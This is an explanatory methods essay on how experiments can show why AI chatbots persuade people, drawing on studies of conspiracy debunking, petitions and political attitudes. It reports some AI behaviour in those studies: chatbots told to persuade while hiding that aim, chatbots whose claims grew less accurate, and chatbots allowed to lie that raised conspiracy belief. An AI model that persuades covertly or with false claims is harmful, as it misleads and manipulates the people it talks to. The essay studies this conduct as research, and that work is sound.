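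## What manipulation checks can and cannot show

Manipulation checks measure whether an experimental condition changed what it was meant to change. Researchers who tell an AI to give evidence, or to mention the charge only once, can use them to find out whether it did. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, trace the advice to use these checks back to Leon Festinger, who warned in 1953 that experimenters can rarely assume a procedure creates the state they intend.

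A manipulation check has to show that the condition changed the intended cause and left other causes alone. According to the abstract of *Making inferential leaps*, the aim of a manipulation is to change the construct of interest "and only that construct". Many checks cover only the intended cause.

### An evidence condition that changes too much

Suppose researchers compare two versions of the persuasive chat about the city-centre charge. In one, the AI supports its points with figures and studies, and in the other it argues without them. The evidence version raises support by 4 points more. The checks give these averages:

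| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkable claims per chat | 6 | 24 |
| Words per reply | 120 | 280 |
| "The replies were easy to follow" (0–100) | 64 | 72 |
| "The AI is an expert on transport" (0–100) | 55 | 70 |

The number of claims shows that the AI followed its instructions. But the evidence version was also longer, more fluent and more authoritative, and each of these differences could explain some of the 4 points. Psychologists call the ease of taking something in processing fluency, and people can mistake it for truth or merit. If the researchers had reported only the number of claims, the experiment would have looked like a clean test of evidence.

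Conditions in actual experiments have similar side effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a prompt to argue using information led one version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The prompt also lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI write shorter, slower messages, participants found its arguments weaker but the AI more human.

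Participants also draw conclusions that don't appear in any transcript. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed 3,080 Americans a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons, described to some as a democracy and to others as not a democracy. They then asked about ten other features of the country, such as its wealth, religion and oil reserves. With the basic description, the two groups' answers differed on all ten. People told it was a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that traded with the United States. If they were also less willing to support an attack, any of those beliefs could be the reason.

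Information equivalence is the assumption that the version a participant sees does not affect background beliefs the researchers did not mean to change. In symbols, Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every participant i, where Z is the version shown and B stands for those beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues expect the assumption to fail often, because people who learn one fact reasonably revise their beliefs about whatever usually goes with it. A participant who sees an AI cite a dozen studies may conclude that most transport experts favour the charge, even if the AI never says so.

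Suppose the evidence version convinces an extra 40% of participants that the case rests on solid research and shifts the average rating by 4 points. If the version affects ratings only through this belief, the belief's average effect on those participants is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points. If 1 of the 4 points comes from the AI's apparent expertise instead, the belief's average effect is 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 points.

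Researchers can look for such problems with placebo tests, which ask about beliefs that the condition should not affect. Dafoe and colleagues also tried three ways of preventing the problem. Telling people to think of the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying the country's trade and alliances reduced differences in beliefs about those features but not about religion or race. Making the country's political system depend on an accident worked best. In that version, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and the country stays democratic if the president survives but becomes a military dictatorship if the president dies.

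In the charge study, researchers could tell everyone that a coin toss decides whether the AI can look up research, and then tell them the result. Participants whose AI had no figures would then have less reason to think that none existed. But in another of Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, a lottery for childcare places reduced but did not remove differences in what people believed about an employer, perhaps because people who lost assumed there were few places. Background differences do not always overturn a result. In all the main versions of the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy.

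### Coding the AI's text

Some manipulation checks use the transcripts, for example by having a person or a program count the statements that could be verified. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o's claim counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at r = 0.87, and another model's accuracy ratings correlated with theirs at r = 0.84. These correlations show that the models ranked conversations in roughly the same order as the fact-checkers did, but not that the counts were right, because doubling every count would leave the correlation unchanged.

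Researchers can also map the AI's arguments by listing the reasons it gave in the charge chat and linking each to the conclusion it supports. The map could show that two versions with the same number of claims used them differently, for instance if one gave six separate reasons and the other gave six statistics about air quality.

Participants never notice this kind of check, so it can't affect their answers. Researchers can also use the same transcripts to detect side effects by counting words and mentions of the charge. But the check measures only what the AI offered, and a participant who skims 24 claims may absorb two of them.

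The same instructions can also produce very different text in another study. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which tested whether disclosing an AI's persuasive intent reduces its influence, reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the political positions from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Its chatbot made 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The paper calls its newer model the most obvious explanation but includes no controlled comparison. Researchers who repeat an evidence condition with a newer AI should therefore count the claims again.

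### Asking participants

Participants can report things that a transcript does not contain, such as how much they learned, whether they felt understood and whether they enjoyed the conversation. But people who have been persuaded may rate everything about the conversation more highly. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences answers to specific questions.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. They told the AI to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what donations achieve. Afterwards, participants rated their conversation partner on 14 items covering seven strategies. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Its lead was 10.3 points on the strategy it had been told to use, but 12.6 points on building up commitments and 15.0 on helping people to plan their action. The AI may have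 used those other strategies too, but the researchers warn that the high ratings across all items may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

A halo effect makes self-reported learning look like a cause of persuasion. If people who come to support the charge for any reason then say they learned a lot, reported learning will correlate with attitude change even if nobody learned anything. Asking about qualities that no version should affect can help, because a halo effect would raise those ratings too. People can also feel informed when they have been misinformed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were.

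Open questions let people name causes that the researchers did not think of. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what they found persuasive. In most of the 584 coded answers, people cited facts, evidence and logic tailored to them, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise. The researchers asked the others why the AI was unpersuasive, and in the 474 coded answers, people complained of thin evidence but also said the AI seemed untrustworthy or biased.

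These answers fit an argument-driven account, and the researchers read them that way. But the answers are weak evidence by themselves, partly because the two groups answered different questions. People also have limited insight into why they changed their minds, so someone moved by repetition would probably not mention it, and "the facts convinced me" is a more flattering explanation than "it sounded clever".

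### Testing participants

Participants cannot pass a factual test just by having a good impression of the AI. In *No Harm in Checking*, Kane and Barabas (2018) use factual questions to assess whether people in online experiments are paying attention. In the charge study, the test could include a question about how much traffic had fallen in a city the AI described. The gardening group would take the same test to show how many people could answer without the persuasive chat.

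Researchers have to choose between testing recall of what the AI said and testing knowledge of the facts. A participant who believes the AI's false claim that a similar charge halved road deaths will pass a recall test and fail a knowledge test. The recall test is more useful for deciding whether her attitude change was argument-driven, because people can weigh false reasons. But it can't show whether she weighed the claim, because she may remember a figure she dismissed or forget one that convinced her.

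Some tests measure only attention. A trap question appears to ask, for example, which sports a person plays, but the small print tells them to ignore the question and click elsewhere. Hauser and colleagues describe a study in which more than 30% of participants failed such a question, and only those who passed were affected by the experimental treatment. Analysing only the people who pass can undo the random assignment if the test comes after the chat. Long, detailed replies may bore the least interested participants, making them more likely to fail, so the people left in the evidence group would be keener on the subject than those left in the other group. Attention also changes during a survey. In another study that Hauser and colleagues cite, the correlation between passing one trap question and passing another was only 0.38 to 0.46.

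### How checks can change the result

Hauser and colleagues argue that a manipulation check is itself part of the experiment, and that participants notice it and try to make sense of it. They found a manipulation check in 204 of 614 empirical articles from five psychology journals. In 180 of the 204, the check was a verbal question that always came at the same point in the study, so readers could not tell whether it had affected the result.

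Asking a manipulation-check question before measuring the outcome can remove an effect or create one. In one study, making people feel sorrow lowered their life satisfaction, but the effect disappeared when researchers first asked about their feelings, perhaps because this reminded people where the sorrow had come from. In another set of experiments, the ease of recalling something affected people's judgements only if they had first rated how easy it was. If researchers in an AI study ask "How easy were the replies to follow?" before the final rating, they could therefore produce the fluency effect they are trying to detect.

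Asking about the AI's arguments before the final rating can also reveal what the researchers are interested in, or prompt participants to think about arguments they would otherwise have ignored. Asking afterwards avoids influencing the rating but makes the check less reliable, because participants may have forgotten what they thought or may infer it from the rating they just gave. For example, someone who has raised her rating of the charge by 20 points may conclude that the arguments were good.

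Not everyone thinks checks are so risky. Judging by its title, Kane and Barabas's article defends factual questions against this concern, and *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* treats checks as a neglected form of scientific quality control. The evidence on trap questions is mixed. Hauser and a colleague found that they made people reason more carefully on later tasks. But Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues found, as the title *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* indicates, that trap questions did not weaken the known effects of survey questions on one another. In *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017) argue that a check can't rule out alternative explanations of an effect, even though researchers still regard it as a mark of rigour.

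The direct way to find out whether a check interferes is to run the experiment with and without it. In the charge study, this takes four groups:

| | Persuasive chat | Gardening chat | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the arguments before the final rating | 59 | 51 | 8 |
| Not asked | 57 | 51 | 6 |

Here the manipulation check adds 2 points to the effect. But with 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 21.5 points, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 3.8 points. The study could easily detect the persuasive effect and still fail to detect that the check had inflated it by a third.

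Hauser and colleagues prefer to test the manipulation in a separate pilot study, with similar people and shortly before the main experiment. For AI research, the pilot should also use the same model. Hauser and colleagues also recommend measures that participants don't notice, and a chat provides some of these automatically. Researchers could count how often participants ask about the AI's evidence or object to it, or time how long they take to reply. Such behaviour is ambiguous, though, since a long pause may mean careful thought or an interruption.

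### Strategies for winning signatures

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used self-reports to check eight persuasion strategies. Across two preregistered experiments, 14,779 UK adults gave 17,950 responses. Participants talked with an AI about a real petition, such as one on child poverty, facial recognition or pig welfare. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim, while a control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants could then sign the petition with their own name and email address.

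In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the petition's sponsor 4.9 points more of a cash bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to let the sponsor keep money they had raised when they could switch it to another charity. In the second experiment, signing rose by 19.7 points.

The second experiment compared the eight strategies. In seven, the AI used a single approach: stirring emotion, helping people plan when and how to act, describing them as people who act on their values, leading them from small commitments to larger ones, asking them to imagine regretting inaction, giving facts about the issue, or giving facts about what individual action achieves. In the eighth, it could combine any of these.

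After making their choices, participants answered seven sets of questions, one for each single strategy, about how strongly they had experienced what that strategy was meant to produce. This gave 56 averages, one for each combination of strategy and question set. Hackenburg and colleagues tested each strategy by comparing its scores on its own questions with the average for the other seven strategies. Each single strategy generally scored highest on its own questions. A halo alone can't explain this, because it would raise scores on all seven sets together.

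The checks are weaker evidence of whether each strategy left the other causes unchanged. Comparing the strategies with one another rather than with the control group removes any halo effect they share, but it also hides any side effects they share. The combined strategy scored high on nearly every set of questions and got the most signatures. Its high scores may mean that the AI used many techniques well, or that people who had just signed rated everything higher. The questions came after the petition, so a participant might also have concluded from signing that she was someone who acts on her values.

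### Correlations across conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conditions in which participants felt they had learned more were also more persuasive. The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction, and the second had eight, one for each strategy. They compared participants' average rating of how much they had learned in each condition with that condition's effects on support for the petition and on signing it. The 95% intervals below use a standard approximation that treats each condition as one data point.

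| Correlation across conditions | Experiment 1 (15 conditions) | Experiment 2 (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Felt learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |

These correlations compare condition averages. Attitudes changed more in conditions where participants felt, on average, that they had learned more. Because participants were randomly assigned to conditions, traits such as openness can't easily explain the pattern. But if an instruction to give facts also makes the AI sound more expert, that apparent expertise could change attitudes while people also come away feeling informed. The correlation would then be high even if learning had no effect. It also doesn't show that the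 people who felt they learned most changed their attitudes most.

Similarly, a person's attitude may still be related to whether she signs, even though the effects on support and on signing had a near-zero correlation. That correlation means only that researchers could not predict which strategies would win the most signatures from how well they changed attitudes. Even this is uncertain, because with so few conditions the intervals include fairly strong correlations in either direction. The analysis was exploratory in the first experiment and preregistered in the second.

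The randomised comparisons between strategies are stronger evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen instructions, but the two had nearly the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points). In the second, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for winning signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people to plan and 23.7 for the combined strategy. The strategies differed much more in their effects on attitudes, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

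Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. In exploratory analyses, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. They found no sign that this was just because existing supporters had no room left to move on the attitude scale. A supporter who signs after the AI helps her plan when to do it may not have changed her attitude, so we can't tell from her signature whether arguments or exposure changed it.

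## Experiments that remove or change the AI's arguments

Researchers can rerun an AI conversation without one of its elements just by changing a line in the AI's instructions, which is far easier than retraining a human canvasser. To find out how much an effect depends on arguments, they need a group that has the full persuasive chat, a group that has the same chat without the evidence, and an active control group.

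Suppose that in the city-centre charge study the full chat shifts attitudes by 6 points and the chat without evidence shifts them by 2. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 21.5 points, the 95% margin of error on each difference is about 2.7 points. The 4-point drop is statistically significant, but the remaining 2-point effect is not. The researchers could truthfully report that the chat without evidence had no significant effect, even though it kept a third of the original effect.

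### Dialogues with conspiracy believers

The experiment that made this approach popular tested only the full chat against a control. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reported results from 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. According to several influential theories, people hold such beliefs because they satisfy a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, so counterevidence should do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier debunking attempts had failed because they did not address the particular evidence each believer relied on.

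Participants described a theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, which also ran the chats, summarized each theory in one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who rated it above 50. About 60% of them then had three rounds of conversation with the AI, which was given their written reasons and rating and tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest talked with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

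In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasive group than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the persuasive group, 27.4% ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% in the control group. The difference was 12.3 points in a second study, which used a slightly different way of asking for the theory. Overall, belief fell by about 20% of its starting level.

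These comparisons show that the chat changed beliefs, but not why. Costello and colleagues acknowledged that each conversation contained "an admixture of rational argumentation and social cues". They pointed to the transcripts, in which the AI mostly offered evidence and alternative explanations, but transcripts don't show which parts of a conversation changed someone's beliefs.

About 1.2% of participants, roughly two dozen people, named a theory that is true, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not reliably fall, and the effect on them differed from the effect on other participants by about 21 points. If the chat had worked through friendly pressure alone, it should have weakened true beliefs as well. But the group was small, participants were not randomly assigned to true or false theories, and the AI may have conceded the point instead of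 arguing.

In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Journals publish these warnings while they investigate a problem. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The authors had not applied their screening criteria as the manuscript described, and an error in the code for merging data had left extra rows in the public dataset. The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected analysis when it published the notice.

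The figures above come from the original analysis and may change, but the effect probably does not depend on the faulty dataset. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

### Eight versions of the debunking chat

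The follow-up experiment, *Just the Facts*, was designed to find the active ingredient. The researchers had 1,297 people talk with GPT-4 and varied the conversation across eight treatment arms. Five of the changes, and what each one takes away, were these:

| Change to the conversation | What it weakens or removes | Effect on conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learn that the AI aims to change their minds | Any advantage from hidden intent | Persisted |
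| Participants have to debate the AI | A cooperative, agreeable mood | Persisted |
| The AI gives factual information without otherwise trying to persuade | Rhetoric and pressure | Persisted |
| The AI is concise | Sheer volume of text | Persisted |
| The AI tries to persuade without presenting counterevidence | Evidence | None detected |

The four arms in which the effect persisted count against several exposure-driven explanations. If people had changed their minds because they didn't notice that the AI was trying to persuade them, telling them should have protected them. A debate should have made it easier to disagree if they had only wanted to be agreeable. The plain-information arm comes closest to testing whether facts alone are enough, since the AI made no other attempt to persuade.

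These changes could have weakened the effect slightly even though it "persisted". If the researchers divided participants evenly, each arm had about 160 people. In the 2024 experiments, the effects and their standardised sizes imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. With a similar standard deviation here, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be a little over 3 points, so a shorter chat could have reduced persuasion by 2 points without the experiment detecting it. For the same reason, the null result in the last arm is compatible with a small remaining effect, though hardly with one of 12 points or more.

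That null result comes from a randomised comparison, so traits such as open-mindedness cannot easily explain it. They could more easily explain the other main finding, that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change among the persuasive strategies the researchers classified. An instruction can push the AI towards or away from reasoning, but within an arm its tactics depend on what each person writes. A participant who writes that jet fuel cannot melt steel gives the AI something much more definite to answer than one who writes that governments always lie, and the second participant may also be less willing to change her mind. The AI's reasoning would then appear to cause a difference that existed before the conversation began.

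Open-mindedness could also inflate the estimate, as openness did in the charge study. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a readiness to look for evidence against one's own views, changed their beliefs more, and they may also have prompted the AI to give more reasoning. The word "only" also needs caution, because a tactic the AI seldom used could have worked without being detected. The mediation result agrees with the randomised one but adds little to it.

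A later project changed what evidence the AI could offer but still let it give evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. When the AI was allowed to lie, it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. When the researchers told it to provide only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracies dropped sharply.

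This fits the view that the chats persuade people through the material the AI presents, whether or not it is true. But an AI told to be accurate while defending a false theory may also qualify its claims, concede objections or sound half-hearted. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories, and a refusal lowers persuasion without showing which part of the chats had been persuading people.

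### Persuasion without new facts

The null result in *Just the Facts* seems to conflict with an experiment on "street epistemology", a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to believe something and how reliable that method is. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* studied people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. Some talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then discussed their reservations, without introducing facts or statistics. Others reflected on their reasons or reservations without an AI. Belief weakened in all of these groups, and no two differed significantly.

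Part of the fall may come from regression to the mean rather than reflection. The researchers measured change from before to after in people selected for their high ratings, and some people give a high rating partly by chance and a lower one the next time. In the 2024 study, belief fell by about 1% and 3% in the two control groups, whose conversations had nothing to do with conspiracies. Without a comparison group that only rated their belief twice, nobody can tell how much of the fall the questions caused.

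If reflection caused some of the change, that change could still have been argument-driven. A person who is asked about her doubts may remember a good objection that the AI never mentioned and give it weight. So removing the AI's evidence from a conversation doesn't remove every reason a person might have to change her mind. An AI that asks questions also behaves very differently from one that, as in the null arm, keeps pressing its conclusion without support.

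A political version of the same idea did poorly. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with GPT-4 in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. The AI always argued against the participant's existing view. In one condition it conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons for change. The researchers told the AI not to introduce new arguments.

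The interview was often the least persuasive of the four methods Argyle and her co-authors tested, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes. They had predicted it would be the most persuasive, since people tend to resist arguments from outside. An AI that draws out people's own reasons may work better on conspiracy theories they already half doubt than on political positions that are part of a wider outlook. But the two experiments measured change so differently that the contrast may also come from their designs.

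### Giving the AI more information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested the effect of telling an AI to use more arguments. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to present the issue in terms of the listener's moral values (moral reframing), or to use deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask about people's experiences and listen without judging. The information instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

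The AI shifted attitudes by 10.6 points with the information instruction, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the basic instruction to be persuasive. The next best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Human canvassers developed some of these techniques for conversations in which the relationship matters, so their weaker results here suggest that a pleasant exchange with an AI does not replace material about the issue. The AI may also have used the techniques badly.

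The AI also made factual claims with the basic instruction, so the 8.3 points may already include some effect of evidence. The 2.3 points that the information instruction added therefore do not measure the total contribution of arguments. Researchers would need an arm without evidence to see how much of the effect remains. The information instruction also made the AI produce more claims and less accurate ones, so the gain may come from the quantity of information rather than its quality.

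In a second test from the same project, the researchers did not tell the AI to prefer facts. They trained a separate model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's attitude most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction. In open-source models this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, and the selected replies contained about one more fact-checkable claim per conversation. Selecting replies only for predicted persuasiveness therefore led the AI to make more factual claims, though the selected replies may also have differed in ways the researchers did not count.

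Experiments on elections have found similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, December 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations shifted candidate preferences by more than video advertisements usually do. The chatbots relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers told them not to use facts.

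This extends the removal test from conspiracy theories to choices between politicians, where people have stronger loyalties and no single fact settles the matter. It doesn't show that the facts were accurate, and chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

### Personal data

If people respond to reasons, an AI that knows more about them might choose better reasons. Levers tested three ways of using personal information: giving the AI a participant's initial rating and written reasons; training models on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party; and using the same details to select replies. These methods raised the effect by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than 1 point.

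Argyle and colleagues found much the same. A single message that GPT-4 wrote for everybody changed attitudes about as much as messages it tailored to each participant's demographic and political background.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* is often contrasted with these results. In that experiment, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's position were 81% higher after debating GPT-4 with access to their personal information than after debating a human. If half of the people who debated a human had moved, about 64% of those who debated the AI would have. But the comparison changes both the debater and the information available, so the 81% is not an estimate of the effect of personal data alone.

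The weak effect of personal data also does not show that tailoring is useless, because the AI can still tailor its answers to what a person says in the conversation. Someone who tells the AI that she needs her car for night shifts will get an answer about night shifts, whether or not it has her age and party on file. These experiments varied the information the AI had beyond what people told it in the chat. The tailoring that Costello and his co-authors considered important in 2024, answering the person's own evidence, was largely present even in the conditions without personalisation.

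### Conversation against static text

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested whether conversation itself matters by also having some participants read a persuasive 200-word message by the same model. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in the message (41% more), and GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points more persuasive (52% more). These figures imply that the message alone shifted attitudes by about 7 points.

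A 200-word message that takes about a minute to read produced roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation, or 7 points. Its readers had no partner to please and no polite exchange to get caught up in, so these cannot explain the 7 points. The arguments can explain them, as can the reader's trust in whoever wrote the message. The remaining 3 points or so are harder to interpret, because the conversation contains more text, takes longer, and answers people's objections.

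A fixed list of facts may also change beliefs less than a conversation about them. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 American adults on conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. One group discussed its theory with a chatbot for at least five rounds, another received a sheet of 15 facts with citations, and a third chatted about cats and dogs. For the attempt on Trump, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that the conversation lowered conspiracy beliefs relative to the fact sheet or the unrelated chat (d = 0.38).

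The researchers' analysis of the language in those chats suggests that the AI did this by encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as by rebutting claims with facts. Shortly after such an event, there are few established facts to cite, so an AI would have to rely more on advice to wait. "We do not know yet" is also a reason to be less confident, and people can weigh it like any other reason. As with the mediation result, though, the researchers inferred this explanation from what the AI happened to write and did not randomly assign the approaches it used.

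Argyle and colleagues found that a generic message, a tailored message and a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly all shifted attitudes by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points. They took this as a challenge to the elaboration likelihood model, under which a conversation should make people think harder about the issue and change their minds more.

The two sets of results may disagree partly because the added effect of conversation is small in absolute terms. By their own calculation, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences between methods only if they were larger than about 1.5 points. If conversation adds 41% to 52%, as it did in the UK, it would add only 1 to 2 points to a static effect of 2.5 to 4 points, and their experiments could easily have missed that. In proportional terms, the two sets of results are compatible.

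The conversations also differed. Argyle and colleagues' participants spent from a few seconds to a few minutes on the message or chat, while the UK conversations averaged nine minutes. Argyle and her co-authors told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade one another, which is unlikely to produce dense evidence. If conversation persuades more mainly because it lets the AI present more information, a short, chatty exchange should have little advantage over a well-written message.

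Argyle and colleagues tried to make sure that the arguments were the same in every condition, which would remove this advantage. They had a model summarise the AI's main argument to each participant in one sentence, then plotted numerical representations of the summaries' meanings. The summaries from the four conditions overlapped closely. This is good evidence that the conditions argued for the same things, but a one-sentence summary leaves out how many supporting facts the AI gave. It also hides differences in kind, since even the interviews, in which the AI was supposed to add no arguments, produced similar summaries.

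Differences in the people and questions might explain why the American effects were smaller overall. Argyle and colleagues asked about immigration and schools, on which many Americans have settled views, and averaged answers to three general questions, such as whether the government should spend more on border security. The UK participants rated statements of the position the AI had defended, and those ratings are easier to shift. Argyle's AI always argued against people's existing opinions, but this probably doesn't explain the smaller effects, because effects in the UK study were larger among people who initially disagreed (15.2 points, compared with 9.4 overall).

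An experiment that settled the question would give one group a conversation and another group a static text with the same arguments, number of claims and length. Each participant in the second group could read the AI's side of someone else's conversation. Only the first group would then get answers to its own objections.

### What a stripped conversation cannot show

An AI without evidence may also lose participants' trust, especially if its replies are evasive. If a participant in the charge study asks how much traffic fell in other cities, the AI in the stripped chat has to change the subject or repeat that the charge is a good idea. She may find the reply odd, or conclude that the AI is hiding something or knows nothing about transport.

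Each of those reactions could lower her support on its own. Suppose the friendly attention and repetition in the stripped chat raise support by 2 points and its evasiveness lowers support by 2. These effects cancel out, so the stripped group ends up level with the gardening group, and the researchers conclude that all 6 points of the full chat's effect came from evidence. In fact, the evidence added 4 points, and the friendly attention and repetition added the other 2.

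This problem is probably worst in the conspiracy experiments. Participants wrote out the evidence for their theory before each chat, so an AI that argues without addressing any of that evidence ignores what they just wrote. A policy conversation can more plausibly rely on values alone, so an AI that argues without evidence may be more persuasive on other subjects than the null result in *Just the Facts* suggests.

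The reverse design, which keeps the evidence and changes the debunker's label, helps somewhat. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the researchers described the debunker to 955 people as either an AI tool or a human expert, and belief fell without significant differences between conditions. So the label matters little when the debunker presents evidence. But this does not show how competent a debunker would seem without evidence, since people judge competence partly by what a speaker says. An AI that cites nothing may lose authority, and changing its label may not restore it.

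Researchers can reduce the problem by giving participants a believable reason for the missing facts, such as a coin toss that decides whether the AI can look up research. They can also replace the evidence with something equally fluent, such as stories about a commuter or an appeal to fairness, so that the AI still has something to say. And they can check whether participants found the AI as competent and candid in the chat without evidence as in the full one. If they did, the smaller attitude change more probably came from removing the evidence itself.

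## Whether people respond to good arguments or to many claims

An AI that gives evidence usually persuades people more than one that gives none, but participants may be impressed by the number of facts without weighing them. Decades before chatbots, psychologists developed a test for this that varies the quality of the arguments.

### Strong arguments, weak arguments and motivation

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave people a persuasive message with either strong or weak arguments. They also varied whether the message came from an expert and whether the issue affected the audience personally, since people have more reason to think about something that affects them. Attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the issue was personally relevant, and mainly on the speaker's expertise when it was not.

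For the city-centre charge, researchers would write two versions of the AI's case with the same length, tone and number of claims. Half the participants would hear that their own city plans the charge for next year, and the other half that a distant city may adopt it in ten years. With the gardening group at 51, the average ratings might be:

| | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
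| Own city, next year | 51 | 58 | 7 |
| Distant city, in ten years | 54 | 55 | 1 |

A participant swayed by the number of claims, by repetition or by the AI's authority would give the same rating after either version, so the 7-point difference in the top row is argument-driven. In the bottom row, both versions raise ratings by 3 or 4 points over the gardening group, and almost none of that increase depends on the quality of the arguments. If both differences were small, the result would be harder to interpret, because participants might be ignoring the arguments or might be weighing them without being able to tell good from bad.

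Petty and Cacioppo themselves used eighteen short arguments, nine of them strong, for making students pass a comprehensive exam before they graduate. One of the strong arguments, reprinted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002), was that grades at Duke University rose by 31% after the university introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. The weak arguments were about effects such as more anxious students or more support from parents.

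### Who decides that an argument is strong

Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by testing them on readers who were told to think about them. A message was strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, objected that this defines an argument's quality by its persuasive effect and not by any independent standard, a problem he also reviewed with Sally Jackson in 1995. In an earlier book, he wrote that finding that strong arguments persuade attentive people is like finding that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment failed to show it, he wrote, researchers would blame their materials, not the theory.

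Areni writes in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that researchers have typically distinguished strong arguments from weak ones by pretests or by their own ad hoc interpretations. This weakness probably also affects the studies behind the 134 effects that, according to Simply Psychology, broadly confirmed the model's central prediction.

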